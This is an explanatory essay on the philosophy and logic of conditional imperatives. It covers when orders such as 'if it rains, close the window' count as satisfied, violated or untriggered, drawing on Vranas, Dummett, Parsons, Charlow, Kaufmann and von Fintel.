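# Conditional imperatives and when standing orders are satisfied or violated

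## Orders, conditions and the four possible outcomes

"If it rains, close the window" is a conditional order, which requires something of its recipient only if something else happens. Philosophers, logicians and linguists call such orders conditional imperatives, and they use "imperative" for requests, instructions and advice as well as for commands in the military sense. "Order" can refer to all of these.

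A conditional order, such as "If it rains, close the window", has two parts. Logicians call the condition, "it rains", the antecedent and the required act, closing the window, the consequent. The condition can be true or false, while the act is something to be done. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, gives this mixture as one reason why a logic of orders cannot simply copy the ordinary logic of statements.

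Since it may rain or stay dry, and the window may be closed or open, things can turn out in four ways.

| Weather | Window | What became of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Closed | Satisfied |
| Rain | Open | Violated |
| Dry | Closed | Disputed: satisfied, or neither satisfied nor violated |
| Dry | Open | Disputed: satisfied, or neither satisfied nor violated |

In *Imperative conditionals*, Parsons (2015) considers the order "attack at dawn if the weather is fine" and describes four possible worlds, one for each combination of weather and action. The theories he compares differ over a good deal, but they agree about what happens when the condition is met. If the weather is fine, troops who attack have done what the order required, and troops who stay in camp have not.

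Suppose the person who gave the order about the window asks, at the end of a dry day, whether it was carried out. "Yes" seems defensible, since nothing went wrong, but "There was nothing to carry out" seems at least as natural. An order whose condition does not hold is untriggered, a term that leaves open which answer is right. Vranas lists five rival terms from earlier writers, including "bypassed", "inapplicable" and "void", but prefers "avoided". That term can mislead because it suggests that somebody took steps to escape the order, and on a dry day nobody need have done anything.

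Vranas and his opponents both treat the two dry rows alike, even though the agent closes the window in only one of them. Vranas counts the order as avoided in both rows, while his opponents count it as satisfied in both. Closing the window on a dry day does not violate the order. It would violate a different one, "close the window if and only if it rains", which combines "if it rains, close it" with "if it does not rain, don't close it". A speaker who likes fresh air may well mean that stronger order but utter the plain one. The argument is then about which order the speaker gave, and this must be settled before the table can be applied.

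### Why orders are satisfied or violated, and not true or false

Someone who hears "Close the window!" can refuse or ask why, but cannot sensibly answer "That's not true". The same answer makes sense in reply to a statement such as "You are on time", and *Imperatives* (Kaufmann 2019) discusses it as a standard test for distinguishing orders from statements. *Compliance and Command III* (Fine) illustrates the contrast with a robot that receives statements to believe and orders to follow, and has to work out from both what to do. Given the order "If it rains, close the window", the robot also needs the information that it is raining to work out that it should close the window.

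Some theorists nevertheless give orders truth conditions. On one family of views, "close the window" means roughly what "you must close the window" means, and that sentence can be true. Charlow's *The Meaning of Imperatives* explains how such a view can hold even though "that's not true" fails as a reply to an order. The ordinary notion of truth plainly does not apply to orders, but a theorist may still use a technical one that does. Kaufmann defends a theory of this kind and argues that the reply tests only whether the speaker made an assertion. Charlow doubts that orders mean propositions at all, though he thinks a "must" proposition may help explain what they mean.

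Who is right matters little here. Suppose the order does mean "if it rains, you must close the window", and that this is true. It is still true on the evening when rain is coming in through the open window, which is exactly when the householder will want to repeat it. We therefore cannot tell from its truth what became of the order, and need a separate pair of terms, "satisfied" and "violated", to describe that.

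Logicians arrived at the same two terms through a puzzle about inference. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas 2010) describes a restaurant sign that forbids entry unless you have a reservation and are properly dressed. A bystander tells a well-dressed stranger, "Don't enter if you don't have a reservation", and explains that this follows from the sign. The inference seems valid, but valid inferences are supposed to preserve truth, and neither the sign nor the remark is true or false. Philosophers call this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma. The usual response is to find a substitute for truth, and satisfaction is one of the two main candidates.

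The other candidate is bindingness. An order is binding, in Vranas's usage, if there is an undefeated reason to do what it requires. Bindingness is independent of satisfaction, since someone may satisfy a pointless order or violate one backed by excellent reasons. Knowing whether someone satisfied or violated an order is therefore not enough to tell whether they acted well.

Satisfying an order also differs from obeying it. An order is satisfied when what it requires is the case, whatever the agent's motive, and obeyed when the agent satisfies it intentionally. If someone shouts "Get out!" at a person who does not hear but leaves because she wanted to go anyway, the order is satisfied but, on this way of speaking, not obeyed.

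An order may require an act or merely a result. Vranas contrasts "Someone turn off the light", which calls for an action, with "Let there be no light in the room", which a power failure would satisfy. "Close the window" seems to call for an action, but a householder who only wants a dry carpet would be content if the wind blew the window shut. In the table, "closed" stands for the act or the result, whichever the speaker required.

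### The material conditional and vacuous satisfaction

One obvious view is that an order is satisfied just when the matching statement is true. "Close the window", for example, is satisfied just when "you close the window" is true. The logician Richard Montague made a similar proposal, that imperatives have fulfilment conditions where statements have truth conditions. Kaufmann reports that critics of the idea point to odd results when orders contain words such as "if". The statement that matches "if it rains, close the window" is "if it rains, you close the window", so to tell when the order is satisfied, we need to know when that conditional statement is true.

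The standard answer is the material conditional, which makes "if A, then B" false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. It means "not both A and not-B", or equivalently "either not-A or B". Gottlob Frege used it in the new logic he published in 1879, and it now appears in every logic text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* calls it "logic's first surprise", because students seldom find it obviously correct.

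There is still a respectable argument that a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its consequent is false. The sentence "if it's a square, it has four sides", said of a figure nobody has seen, is true if the figure turns out to be a square. It is also true if the figure is an oblong, which has four sides but isn't a square, or a triangle, which is not a square and doesn't have four sides. So a conditional can be true when both parts are true, when only the consequent is true, and when neither is true. If the truth of a conditional depends only on whether its two parts are true, then every conditional that fits one of these three patterns must be true. A conditional with a true condition and a false consequent must be false, because otherwise nobody could safely infer B from "if A, B" and A.

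That argument depends entirely on the assumption, which many philosophers reject. They give examples such as "if you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", said to someone who then keeps her hands in her pockets. Whether the remark was true surely depends on whether the wire was live. On the material reading, it was true simply because she did not touch the wire, and it would have been true even if the wire had been dead. People therefore disagree about conditional statements in the same cases where they disagree about orders, those in which the condition is false. This makes it hard to settle the dry days by appeal to a logic textbook, since the textbook's answer is disputed for statements too.

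If conditional orders work like material conditionals, "if it rains, close the window" is satisfied on every dry day. An order that counts as satisfied only because its condition did not hold is vacuously satisfied. According to Vranas, the philosopher Michael Dummett would accept this result and count "if it rains, run" as satisfied when it does not rain. Vranas rejects it and gives orders whose condition does not hold a third status, neither satisfied nor violated.

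The order "If it both rains and doesn't rain, close the window" has a condition that can never hold. On the material reading, everyone satisfies it at every moment, including people who have never heard of it. On Vranas's reading, nobody could ever satisfy or violate it. On both readings the order requires nothing of anybody, so the difference matters to someone recording afterwards whether it was satisfied, but not to someone deciding what to do next.

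### Two look-alikes

Some sentences with an "if" and an imperative verb are not conditional orders. "If you want to boil water, heat it to 100 degrees" normally conveys a fact about water, as Vranas observes of a nearly identical sentence. A mountaineer could correct it by pointing out that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, but nobody can correct an order in that way. And a cook who wants boiling water but then loses interest hasn't violated anything.

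Linguists call sentences of this type anankastic conditionals. The if-part names a goal, and the main clause names a means of reaching it. Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2021), in *Iffy Endorsements*, discuss how a speaker who states the means with "you have to" can go on to advise against the goal because the means is too unpleasant, whereas the same continuation sounds odd after an imperative. The imperative therefore seems to carry some endorsement that a bare report of the means would lack. Even so, the speaker is endorsing a way of getting something the hearer is assumed to want, and a hearer who does not want it has no use for the sentence. Vranas adds that some sentences beginning "if you want" do express conditional orders, so those opening words are not enough to show whether a sentence is one.

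The second look-alike is "If you are thirsty, take a beer from the fridge". A host who says this is usually offering beer to everyone. The if-part gives a reason the offer might interest them, and a guest who is not thirsty but likes beer may still take one. Linguists call such sentences relevance conditionals, or "biscuit" conditionals, and Kaufmann includes sentences with imperatives among them. The sentence can also be read as an ordinary conditional with an imperative in its main clause, which is how Kaufmann and Kaufmann treat the very similar "If you are hungry, take an apple". A host who is running short of bottles, for example, may mean that the beer is only for thirsty guests. Thirst is a condition of the offer only if the offer lapses for guests who are not thirsty. Unlike an order, an offer can be declined, so a thirsty guest who prefers water has violated nothing.

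### Three open questions

The rows of the table where the condition is not met still need an entry. The first question is whether an untriggered order counts as satisfied or needs a status of its own. The choice affects what follows from an order and whether a person who did nothing all day can truthfully report having done what the order required.

Nobody in the house controls whether it rains, but many conditions are within the agent's power. A child whose mother says "if you go out, wear your coat" can put on the coat or stay indoors. The second question is whether a person under an order may prevent the condition from holding to avoid having to perform the required act. Deciding how to classify untriggered orders does not answer this question. Somebody who holds that such an order is neither satisfied nor violated still has to say whether the agent was wrong to prevent the condition.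 Staying indoors to avoid wearing a coat seems harmless, but there are conditions that nobody giving an order would want the agent to tamper with.

The third question is how to score standing orders, which apply repeatedly and can have different outcomes on different days. Fine distinguishes "take an umbrella if it is raining", said to someone on her way out of the door, from "take an umbrella if it rains", given as standing advice for a range of situations. Suppose it rains on four days in a month of thirty, and the window is closed on three of those four. Someone who counts the dry days as satisfied will report twenty-nine successes out of thirty, and someone who leaves them out will report three out of four.

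## Reading the order as a demand that a conditional be true

The two-valued reading treats "if it rains, close the window" as an order to make the statement "if it rains, you close the window" true. Dry days pose no problem on this reading, because the statement is either true or false on any day, so the order is either satisfied or violated. The three-valued reading instead gives a conditional order a separate status when its condition isn't met.

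### The case for two values

The two-valued reading comes from a common idea about what orders mean. Someone who understands an order knows which outcomes would comply with it, so a theorist can take the order's content to be the set of those outcomes. Parsons, who ends up preferring a different theory, works this out with his four possible worlds. The set for "Attack at dawn" contains the two worlds where the troops attack, one with fine weather and one with bad. The set for "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine" contains three, since the order rules out only fine weather without an attack. A commander who gives the conditional order makes only that outcome impermissible.

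If F is the set of worlds with fine weather and D the set of worlds in which the troops attack, the content of the conditional order is (not-F) ∪ D, which is also the set of worlds in which the matching material conditional is true. "If" therefore means the same in orders as in statements, which is an advantage of this reading because people don't seem to learn a separate meaning for each. A speaker who says "you will attack at dawn if the weather is fine" tells the troops that the actual world will be in this set, while a speaker who gives the order tells them to make sure that it is.

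Charlow (2013), in *Logic and Semantics for Imperatives*, describes a simple formal language that fits this picture, though he thinks it inadequate. Putting an exclamation mark in front of any statement turns it into an order, so if B stands for "you close the window", !B stands for "close the window". The only way to write a conditional order in this language is !(A → B). Philosophers call this the wide-scope form because the order covers the condition as well as the act.

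This reading also extends easily to complicated orders, because a two-valued theorist only has to work out when the matching statement would be true. "Attack at dawn if and only if the weather is fine" is satisfied in two cases, when the weather is fine and there is an attack, and when there is neither. Such orders are harder to explain if a conditional order is a special two-part act, with one slot for a condition and one for a command. Parsons notes that "unless" and "only if" fit into two slots after some rewording, but "if and only if" does not, and longer orders need even more slots.

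Even opponents of the reading use the set of outcomes it picks out. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, Vranas (2011) considers someone who is told "if you meet her, warn her" and avoids meeting her because he doesn't want to warn her. Vranas counts this order as untriggered but calls it "obeyed", which he redefines to mean "not violated" without claiming that this is ordinary usage. An order is obeyed in this sense in exactly the outcomes that satisfy it on the two-valued reading.

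The order must demand that the conditional be true, not that the agent make it true. Vranas reports that Anthony Kenny considered the order "make it the case that if he proposes you marry him". If he never proposes, and she did nothing to prevent it, she has not satisfied that order, because she did not make the conditional true. "Let it be the case that if he proposes you marry him" avoids the problem, because it is satisfied no matter who or what makes the conditional true.

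### Dummett and the missing coat

Michael Dummett defended the two-valued reading in his 1959 essay "Truth", where he resisted an analogy between orders and bets. A person can bet that you will marry a certain man, on condition that he proposes. If there is no proposal, the bettor neither wins nor loses. But a person who bets that the material conditional "if he proposes, you will marry him" is true wins if there is no proposal. If conditional orders were like the first bet, an order whose condition was not met would be neither satisfied nor violated.

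Dummett's counterexample, as Vranas reports it, is the order "if you go out, wear your coat". A child who gets this order from her mother cannot find her coat, so she stays in to comply. It is natural to say that she has complied, since she did what she could to respect the order and did it because of the order. If complying with an order is the same as satisfying it, then this order was satisfied even though it was never triggered, because she did not go out. Conditional bets work differently, since someone who prevents the condition from holding has called off the bet and has not won it.

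Dummett then equated the mother's order with "don't go out without wearing your coat". This is an unconditional prohibition, and people satisfy a prohibition by not doing what it forbids. A child who spends the whole day in bed satisfies it. If the two sentences express the same order, she also satisfies "if you go out, wear your coat", even if she never thought about her coat.

That covers conditions within the hearer's power, but the hearer of an order about a window cannot control whether it rains. For conditions of this kind, Dummett appealed to the consequences of giving orders. Someone who violates an order is liable to punishment, but someone who satisfies it, or whose order is untriggered, is neither liable to punishment nor entitled to a reward. Winning a bet brings money that having it called off does not, but Dummett found no corresponding difference between satisfied and untriggered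 orders. He concluded that the distinction between them was "void of significance".

The premise about rewards has exceptions. A father might pay his daughter a coin each time she closes the window because of rain, and she could not claim the coin on a dry day. Dummett could answer that the father owes the coin under a separate promise, which itself mentions rain, and that the order entitles her to nothing. That seems right, but it shows only that rewards and punishments give no reason to draw the distinction, and there may be other reasons.

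### Replies from Holdcroft and Vranas

Vranas answers each step of Dummett's argument by drawing on a 1971 discussion by the philosopher David Holdcroft. He says the child who stays in has "complied" only in the sense that she has not violated the order. One can avoid violating an order without satisfying it, so Dummett's conclusion does not follow. Promises give this some support. If you promise a man that you will marry him if he proposes, and he never does, it sounds wrong to say that you kept your promise. Shelly Kagan, whom Vranas cites, finds it more natural to say that you did not have to keep it.

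The child is a harder case than the promise because she acted on the order, whereas someone who never received a proposal did nothing about the promise. Vranas can still accurately say that the child stayed in to avoid violating her mother's order. Her case therefore fits both readings, and it supports Dummett only if he has some further reason to equate complying with satisfying.

Vranas challenges the claim that the mother's order is really a prohibition by imagining a child who stays in but wears her coat anyway. The child has satisfied "don't go out without wearing your coat", but it seems wrong to say that she has satisfied "if you go out, wear your coat", so the two orders must be different. A follower of Dummett might reply that saying the child satisfied the conditional order suggests that she went out, which makes the report misleading but not false. Vranas can concede this example,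 since a mother who says "if you go out, wear your coat" may well mean the prohibition. He needs only some orders with an "if" that can be neither satisfied nor violated.

His remaining reply concerns conditions outside the hearer's power. Suppose one order for noon is to close the window if it is raining then, and another is that it must not be raining then if you leave the window open. The two orders look different, and hardly anyone would give the second. Yet exactly the same outcome violates both, namely rain with the window open. The three-valued reading distinguishes them by the outcomes that satisfy them.

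| Noon | Window | "If it rains, close the window" | "If you don't close the window, let it not rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Closed | Satisfied | Untriggered |
| Rain | Open | Violated | Violated |
| Dry | Closed | Untriggered | Untriggered |
| Dry | Open | Untriggered | Satisfied |

The two-valued reading replaces "untriggered" with "satisfied" throughout, so the last two columns become identical and the two sentences express a single order. Vranas concludes that the distinction between "satisfied" and "untriggered" matters, because without it nobody could tell these orders apart by their logical structure. He adds that Dummett implicitly granted that the distinction exists by calling it insignificant.

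### Orders turned round

The contrapositive of "if A, then B" is "if not-B, then not-A". A material conditional and its contrapositive always have the same truth value. Vranas defines two orders as contrapositives if the same outcomes violate both and no outcome satisfies both. The two orders in the table fit this definition. On the two-valued reading, giving an order always amounts to giving its contrapositive too.

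Parsons thinks this points to a more general fault, which he calls the asymmetry of conditional commands. Troops ordered to "attack at dawn if the weather is fine" are supposed to fit their attacking to the weather, not the weather to their attacking. But if the order means only that a material conditional is to be true, it is equivalent to "let the weather not be fine if you do not attack", which seems to require them to fit the weather to their attacking.

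A defender of the two-valued reading could reject the material conditional and keep the rest of the theory. On some theories that make "if" stronger than the material conditional, a conditional is not equivalent to its contrapositive. An order to make such a conditional true would not be equivalent to the absurd order about the weather.

Parsons replies that the asymmetry would be lost anyway. Whatever "if" means, there must be some worlds in which the troops comply without attacking, because otherwise the order would be to attack regardless. Those worlds presumably have something in common, most likely to do with the weather. The order then amounts to "either attack or bring about whatever those worlds have in common". The troops could comply by doing either, and nothing in the order's content implies that they should attack rather than bring about the other condition, because a set of outcomes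 specifies only which combinations are acceptable.

### Does control explain the asymmetry?

The direction may come from what the hearer can control and not from the meaning of the order. Soldiers can decide whether to attack but not whether the sun shines, so anyone who hears the order takes it to be about attacking. On this explanation, the two-valued reading gives the right content, and the hearer works out how to comply from what she controls. The explanation would also answer Vranas's example of rain at noon. His two sentences would express the same order, and the second would sound absurd only because it seems to put the hearer in charge of the rain.

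Parsons offers two tests of this. In the first, the officer has a machine that controls the weather. If the order seemed to be about attacking only because he couldn't control the weather, then with the machine he should be able to take it equally well as being about the weather or the attack. Parsons still hears it as an order about attacking. (Whether the officer may use the machine to get out of attacking is a separate matter.) Parsons concedes that science-fiction cases may be unreliable, so his second test uses a more ordinary pair of orders, "run if you see the tiger" and "see the tiger only if you run".

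A person violates either order if and only if she sees the tiger and doesn't run. Both seeing and running are partly within her control. But Parsons thinks that the first order tells her to fit her running to her seeing and leaves it up to her what to see, while the second tells her to fit her seeing to her running and leaves it up to her whether to run. If Parsons is right, the orders differ even when she has roughly equal control over seeing and running.

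People do not usually see things on command, so "See the tiger only if you run" is a strange order, and this weakens the test a little. A bank manager could more naturally tell a clerk "lock the door if you open the safe" or "open the safe only if you lock the door". The first sounds like an order about the door and the second like an order about the safe, but a clerk could follow either one by behaving in exactly the same ways. The orders sound different because they suggest different answers to which act the manager is regulating, and a two-valued theorist could treat that as a matter of emphasis.

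Examples where turning the order round sounds harmless favour the explanation from control. "If you aren't wearing your coat, don't go out" is very close to what Dummett's mother said. Vranas discusses the argument from "if you study engineering, do not study philosophy" to "if you study philosophy, do not study engineering", which many people would accept. Few would accept a similar argument from "if the volcano erupts, flee" to an order that the volcano not erupt if you don't flee. The child controls both going out and wearing the coat, and the student controls both choices of subject, but nobody controls whether the volcano erupts.

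Vranas explains the pattern differently. He thinks that people who accept the engineering argument confuse the conditional order with an unconditional ban on combining the two subjects. That ban is the same whichever subject the speaker mentions first. In the volcano case, people are less likely to confuse the two orders, so they notice that the argument fails.

Vranas also argues directly that the engineering argument is invalid. If it were valid, the argument in the other direction would be too, and the two orders would have equivalent conditions. But "you study engineering" and "you study philosophy" are not equivalent, since a student may do one without the other. A two-valued theorist can easily reply that neither order has a condition in Vranas's sense. He defines an order's condition as the circumstances in which the order is either satisfied or violated, and these must leave some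 circumstances out. On the two-valued reading, each order is satisfied or violated whatever the student does. The argument may reassure people who already accept a third status, but it gives Dummett no reason to change his mind.

So control explains a good deal, including why Dummett's favourite example supports his view and the examples about rain support his opponents' view. It does not explain the tiger pair for anyone who shares Parsons's sense that the two examples differ.

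### The soldier who took a sleeping pill

Parsons has a second argument, the "false conditional" argument, which he credits to a suggestion by Jack Marley-Payne. It applies only to people who think that "if" in statements is stronger than the material conditional. On such theories, a conditional can be false even when its condition does not hold, like the remark about an electric shock when the wire is dead.

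A commander tells a soldier to attack at dawn if the weather is fine. The soldier sees from the forecast that rain is certain and takes a powerful sleeping pill. It rains, and he sleeps through dawn. Suppose someone had told him, after he took the pill, "you will attack at dawn if the weather is fine". On theories that make "if" stronger than the material conditional, that statement is false, because he would have slept through dawn in any weather. So if the commander had ordered him to make the statement true, the soldier disobeyed. Parsons thinks he obviously did not. Either "if" in statements is closer to the material conditional than these theorists suppose, or the commander did not order the soldier to make a conditional true.

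A commander might still be furious with the soldier for making himself useless for the day when the forecast could have been wrong, but that complaint is about readiness. If the commander had also said "be ready to attack at dawn", the soldier would have violated that order by taking the pill, while the order about fine weather would still not have been triggered. Parsons's judgement about the case looks sound once the two orders are distinguished.

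The argument creates a problem for the two-valued theorist whichever conditional they choose. If the conditional is material, the soldier has done nothing wrong, since the weather was bad, but every order is equivalent to its contrapositive. If the conditional is stronger, an order may not be equivalent to its contrapositive, but the soldier has disobeyed. The theorist could use the material conditional for orders and a stronger one for statements. The soldier would then have done nothing wrong, but the theorist would have to give up the claim that "if" means the same thing everywhere, which was one of the main attractions of the reading.

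Charlow objects to the wide-scope form with an example about packing. Someone advises a traveller: if it rains, take the umbrella but leave the sunglasses; if it doesn't rain, take the sunglasses but leave the umbrella; and, since we don't know which it will be, bring both. This advice is sensible, but in the wide-scope form no traveller can follow all of it, because bringing both breaks one of the conditional instructions whether or not it rains. Charlow concludes that the wide-scope form misrepresents conditional orders, and he supports this with another example about robbing someone gently.

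The packing example does not help the three-valued reading, though. If it rains, the instruction about rain is triggered, and a traveller who has brought her sunglasses has violated it on either reading. The problem seems to come from taking "if it rains" to be about the actual weather, when the traveller has to pack without knowing what the weather will be.

### Keeping "if" without the two values

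Parsons offers these arguments tentatively. He is not "entirely sure what to think" about the asymmetry, though he says it provides "at least a case to be answered", and he is just as cautious about the sleeping soldier. He observes that many philosophers are convinced the two-valued reading fails for more or less these reasons, so he accepts its failure for the sake of argument and looks at what could replace it.

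Parsons's own replacement keeps a single meaning for "if" but attaches the order to the consequent alone, giving A → !B instead of !(A → B). "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine" then demands an attack when the weather is fine and rules nothing out when it isn't. "Let the weather not be fine if you do not attack" has its imperative on the weather, so it is not the contrapositive of the original order. Parsons criticises Vranas, who argued from the failure of contraposition, for overlooking this possibility. A theorist can therefore give "if" the same meaning everywhere without accepting the two-valued reading.

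Fine also holds that the content of an order lies in what complies with it, but for him this is a plan, whereas for Parsons's two-valued theorist it is an outcome. A plan assigns actions to situations, so whether to take an umbrella depends on the weather and not the reverse. A plan to take an umbrella when it rains complies with "take an umbrella if it rains", and a plan not to take one when it rains contravenes it. Two people who leave their umbrellas at home on a dry day may thus differ in compliance, because one had planned to take an umbrella if it rained and the other had planned to go without one even then.

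## Orders that are neither satisfied nor violated

Vranas thinks that to know what a conditional order requires, we need to know separately which outcomes satisfy it and which violate it, because some outcomes do neither. By contrast, a statement is false in every case where it isn't true, so anyone who knows when it is true also knows when it is false.

### An order as a pair of propositions

Vranas identifies an order with a pair of propositions, which he writes as ⟨S, V⟩. S is true exactly when the order is satisfied, and V is true exactly when it is violated. S and V cannot both be true, since no outcome both satisfies and violates the same order, but they can both be false, in which case the order is untriggered.

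The order "if he proposes, marry him" is satisfied if he proposes and you marry him, and violated if he proposes and you don't. If he never proposes, the order is untriggered, meaning it is neither satisfied nor violated, even if you propose to him yourself and marry him. The plain order "marry him" is satisfied if you marry him and violated if you don't, so it can never be untriggered.

An order is conditional only if some outcomes neither satisfy nor violate it, so the word "if" is a poor guide to whether an order is conditional. "Close the window if it rains or if it doesn't" and "close the window if and only if it rains" are both unconditional, because every combination of weather and window position either satisfies or violates each order.

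For Vranas, an order is a pair of incompatible propositions, S for its satisfaction and V for its violation. Any such pair makes an order, since a speaker can always say "if S or V is the case, let S be the case". Nothing outside the pair is part of the order, so if a father commands his son to be at the airport by three and a mother merely requests it, they have given the same order. Vranas sets aside instructions with a second-best built in, such as "don't smoke, but if you do, smoke in moderation", because a single pair would count heavy and moderate smoking equally as violations.

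### Reversing an order

Suppose a mother says "if he proposes, marry him," then changes her mind and wants to order the opposite. Vranas distinguishes three orders she might give, which differ only if he doesn't propose.

| Order | He proposes, you marry him | He proposes, you don't marry him | He doesn't propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If he proposes, marry him" | Satisfied | Violated | Untriggered |
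| "If he proposes, don't marry him" | Violated | Satisfied | Untriggered |
| "Let it not happen that he proposes and you marry him" | Violated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| "Let it happen that he proposes and you don't marry him" | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |

Vranas takes "if he proposes, don't marry him" to be the true negation of "if he proposes, marry him." It swaps the satisfaction and violation propositions, turning ⟨S, V⟩ into ⟨V, S⟩, and is still neither satisfied nor violated if he doesn't propose. Negating it again gives back the original order. The two orders that begin with "let" are unconditional, and negating them again never gives back a conditional one. "Let it happen that he proposes and you don't marry him" also requires the man to propose, though the original order required nothing of him.

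The two-valued reading has a problem with opposites. It counts the mother's first order as satisfied if there is no proposal, so swapping "satisfied" and "violated" turns that outcome into a violation. The opposite of "if he proposes, marry him" then becomes an order that he propose and you refuse him. Statements raise the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has seen a certain figure, and someone denies that if it's a pentagon, it has six sides. The denial seems perfectly safe, but if the conditional is material, the denial is false unless the figure is a pentagon.

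A two-valued theorist can reply that the mother is replacing one order with another and need not be negating anything. This avoids the absurd order. But "marry him if he proposes" and "don't marry him if he proposes" are then both satisfied whenever he doesn't propose, so they no longer look like opposites.

### Joining a satisfied order to an untriggered one

Orders can also be given together, as when a householder says "feed the cat, and if it rains, close the window". If the day is dry and somebody feeds the cat, the order about the cat is satisfied and the order about the window is untriggered. Vranas counts the combined order as satisfied.

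| | Second order satisfied | Second order untriggered | Second order violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First order satisfied** | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| **First order untriggered** | Satisfied | Untriggered | Violated |
| **First order violated** | Violated | Violated | Violated |

His argument for the mixed cases uses pairs of orders like "if it rains, close the window" and "if it doesn't rain, close the window", which together amount to "close the window". On any given day one of them is untriggered, and if the window is closed, the other is satisfied. Since "close the window" is also satisfied, the combination of a satisfied order and an untriggered one must be satisfied. By the same reasoning, the combination of a violated order and an untriggered one is violated.

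If S and V are sets of outcomes, the joint order is violated in V ∪ V′ and satisfied in (S ∪ S′) − (V ∪ V′). That is, it is violated if either part is violated, untriggered if both parts are untriggered, and satisfied otherwise. Storer's earlier definition, from 1946, counted the whole as satisfied only if both parts were. So nobody could satisfy the two window orders together under that definition, even though a person who closes the window whatever the weather has done everything both orders require.

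Replacing "untriggered" with "satisfied" throughout the table gives the ordinary two-valued table for "and". The two readings therefore disagree about a list of orders only when none of them was triggered. Both can count a list as satisfied when most of its orders were never triggered. For example, a hotel guest who switches off the light as she leaves has satisfied a card that also tells her what to do in a fire, a flood and a power cut, although the manager has learned nothing about how she would behave in a fire.

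### Bets that are off and promises that never came up

Vranas accepts the analogy with conditional bets that Dummett resisted, and adds an analogy with conditional promises. In *How to do conditional things with words*, von Fintel (2016) considers the bet "If the next throw is odd, I bet $5 it's a five". The bet is off if the throw is even, won if it is a five, and lost if it is a one or a three.

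A bet that the throw will be either even or a five is a bet on the matching material conditional, and it wins on four of the six faces. The conditional bet wins on only one of the three faces that don't call it off. Fair odds are therefore two to one on for the first bet and two to one against for the conditional bet.

Bets, then, do have a third status, since a bet can be called off as well as won or lost. Dummett pointed to money as a difference between bets and orders, but they also differ in how people rank the outcomes. A bettor would rather win than have the bet called off, and would rather have it called off than lose. The householder need not rank her outcomes this way, since she would probably prefer a dry day to a wet one with the window closed. The comparison shows that a third status makes sense, but it doesn't show that orders need one.

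Promises are a closer match because a promise, like an order, puts somebody under a requirement, and a promise whose condition never holds seems to be neither kept nor broken. A two-valued theorist might object that we would say a reliable friend kept all her promises last year without excluding those whose conditions never held, and that this couldn't be true if untriggered promises aren't kept. The table for joined orders suggests an answer, which is that a list of promises counts as kept if she kept at least one and broke none. If none of her promises had been triggered, "she kept them all" would sound like a joke, as we should expect if the whole list is untriggered.

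### Was an order given at all?

Some philosophers go further than Vranas and hold that if the condition fails, there was no order. Parsons reports Dummett's illustration of this view, in which the commander hands over a sealed envelope marked "To be opened in the event that the weather is fine", with a slip inside that reads "Attack at dawn". If the weather is bad, the envelope stays shut and the troops never receive an order to attack.

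Taken literally, the envelope image has two faults. First, troops who hear "attack at dawn if the weather is fine" know what is in the envelope whatever the weather. Second, the words on the outside are a conditional order to open the envelope if the weather is fine, so the image uses one conditional order to explain another. Parsons avoids both by replacing the envelope and the slip with two plain propositions, one for the condition and one for the required act. The speaker's words have the same effect as a plain order to do the required act if the condition is true, and no effect if it is false.

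The view has a counterpart for statements. According to a tradition that includes W. V. Quine and Nuel Belnap, someone who says "if A, B" asserts B on the condition that A, and asserts nothing if A is false. Richard Jeffrey used the envelope to describe conditional statements as early as 1963.

Vranas answers with the example of a forecaster who says "if the wind drops, I predict rain". Suppose the wind keeps blowing. On the conditional-assertion view, she made no assertion. Vranas thinks she clearly asserted that she predicts rain on a certain condition, and if she was sincere, that assertion is true whatever the wind does. She also made a conditional prediction, which turned out neither accurate nor inaccurate. He says the same about advice. Suppose a friend advises you to marry a man if he proposes, and he doesn't. You did receive advice, but it proved "inoperative", so it is only *as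 if* your friend had given none.

This reply looks right, mainly because people act on conditional bets and orders before they know whether the condition holds. Von Fintel rejects Jeffrey's envelope for this reason. A bettor may have to set money aside, and someone under a conditional order may have to get ready to act. Troops told at midnight to attack at dawn if the weather is fine will clean their rifles, and the commander can still cancel the order at four. If bad weather at dawn meant that there had never been an order, nobody could know at midnight whether the troops were under orders, and the commander might have no order to cancel at four.

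A defender of the envelope could make a weaker claim, that the commander did something at midnight but did not thereby forbid the troops to stay in camp in bad weather. Vranas would agree, so the only remaining dispute is whether to call what the commander did "giving an order". Ordinary usage supports Vranas, since a soldier who said at breakfast that there had been no orders overnight would be wrong.

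Von Fintel builds the same idea into a model of conversation. Each person has a to-do list, and a speaker who gives an order proposes a new item for the hearer's list. Each item has an action and a trigger, and the hearer should do the action if the trigger is true. One of his sample lists includes sending an email tonight, with a trigger that is true no matter what. The only other item is drinking one extra beer tonight, with the trigger that the talk goes badly. If the talk goes well, the beer item stays on the list but requires no action.

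### "Unless", "only if" and "otherwise"

Von Fintel's items and Parsons's version of the envelope each consist of a condition and an act. Vranas's pairs instead consist of the outcomes that satisfy an order and the outcomes that violate it. The difference matters for orders more complicated than "if A, do B".

Orders with "unless" and "only if" can be reworded to have a single condition and a single act, but "attack if and only if the weather is fine" can't, because it requires something in both kinds of weather. Adding a special, biconditional kind of order to cover it would lead to infinitely many kinds. Parsons constructs an order with four clauses, which tells the troops to attack unless the weather is fine and otherwise to flee, though only on a Thursday. That order would also need its own kind, and speakers can make such orders as long as they like.

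Von Fintel's lists suggest a solution, which is to let one sentence add several items. "Attack if and only if the weather is fine" would add "if the weather is fine, attack" and "if it isn't, don't". This is natural enough, but it turns one order into two, and each day one of them is untriggered, although the original order never is.

Parsons uses a function instead. The input is how things actually are, and the output is what the hearer must make true in those circumstances. He calls these functions variable compliance conditions, because what counts as complying varies with the circumstances.

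| Order | If the weather is fine | If the weather is not fine |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Attack if the weather is fine | Attack | Anything |
| Attack unless the weather is fine | Anything | Attack |
| Attack only if the weather is fine | Anything | Don't attack |
| Attack if and only if the weather is fine | Attack | Don't attack |
| Attack if the weather is fine; otherwise flee | Attack | Flee |

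"Anything" stands for a requirement that rules nothing out. An unconditional order imposes the same requirement in all circumstances. A longer order doesn't need a new kind of order, only a finer division of the circumstances, for example into fine Thursdays, wet Thursdays and so on.

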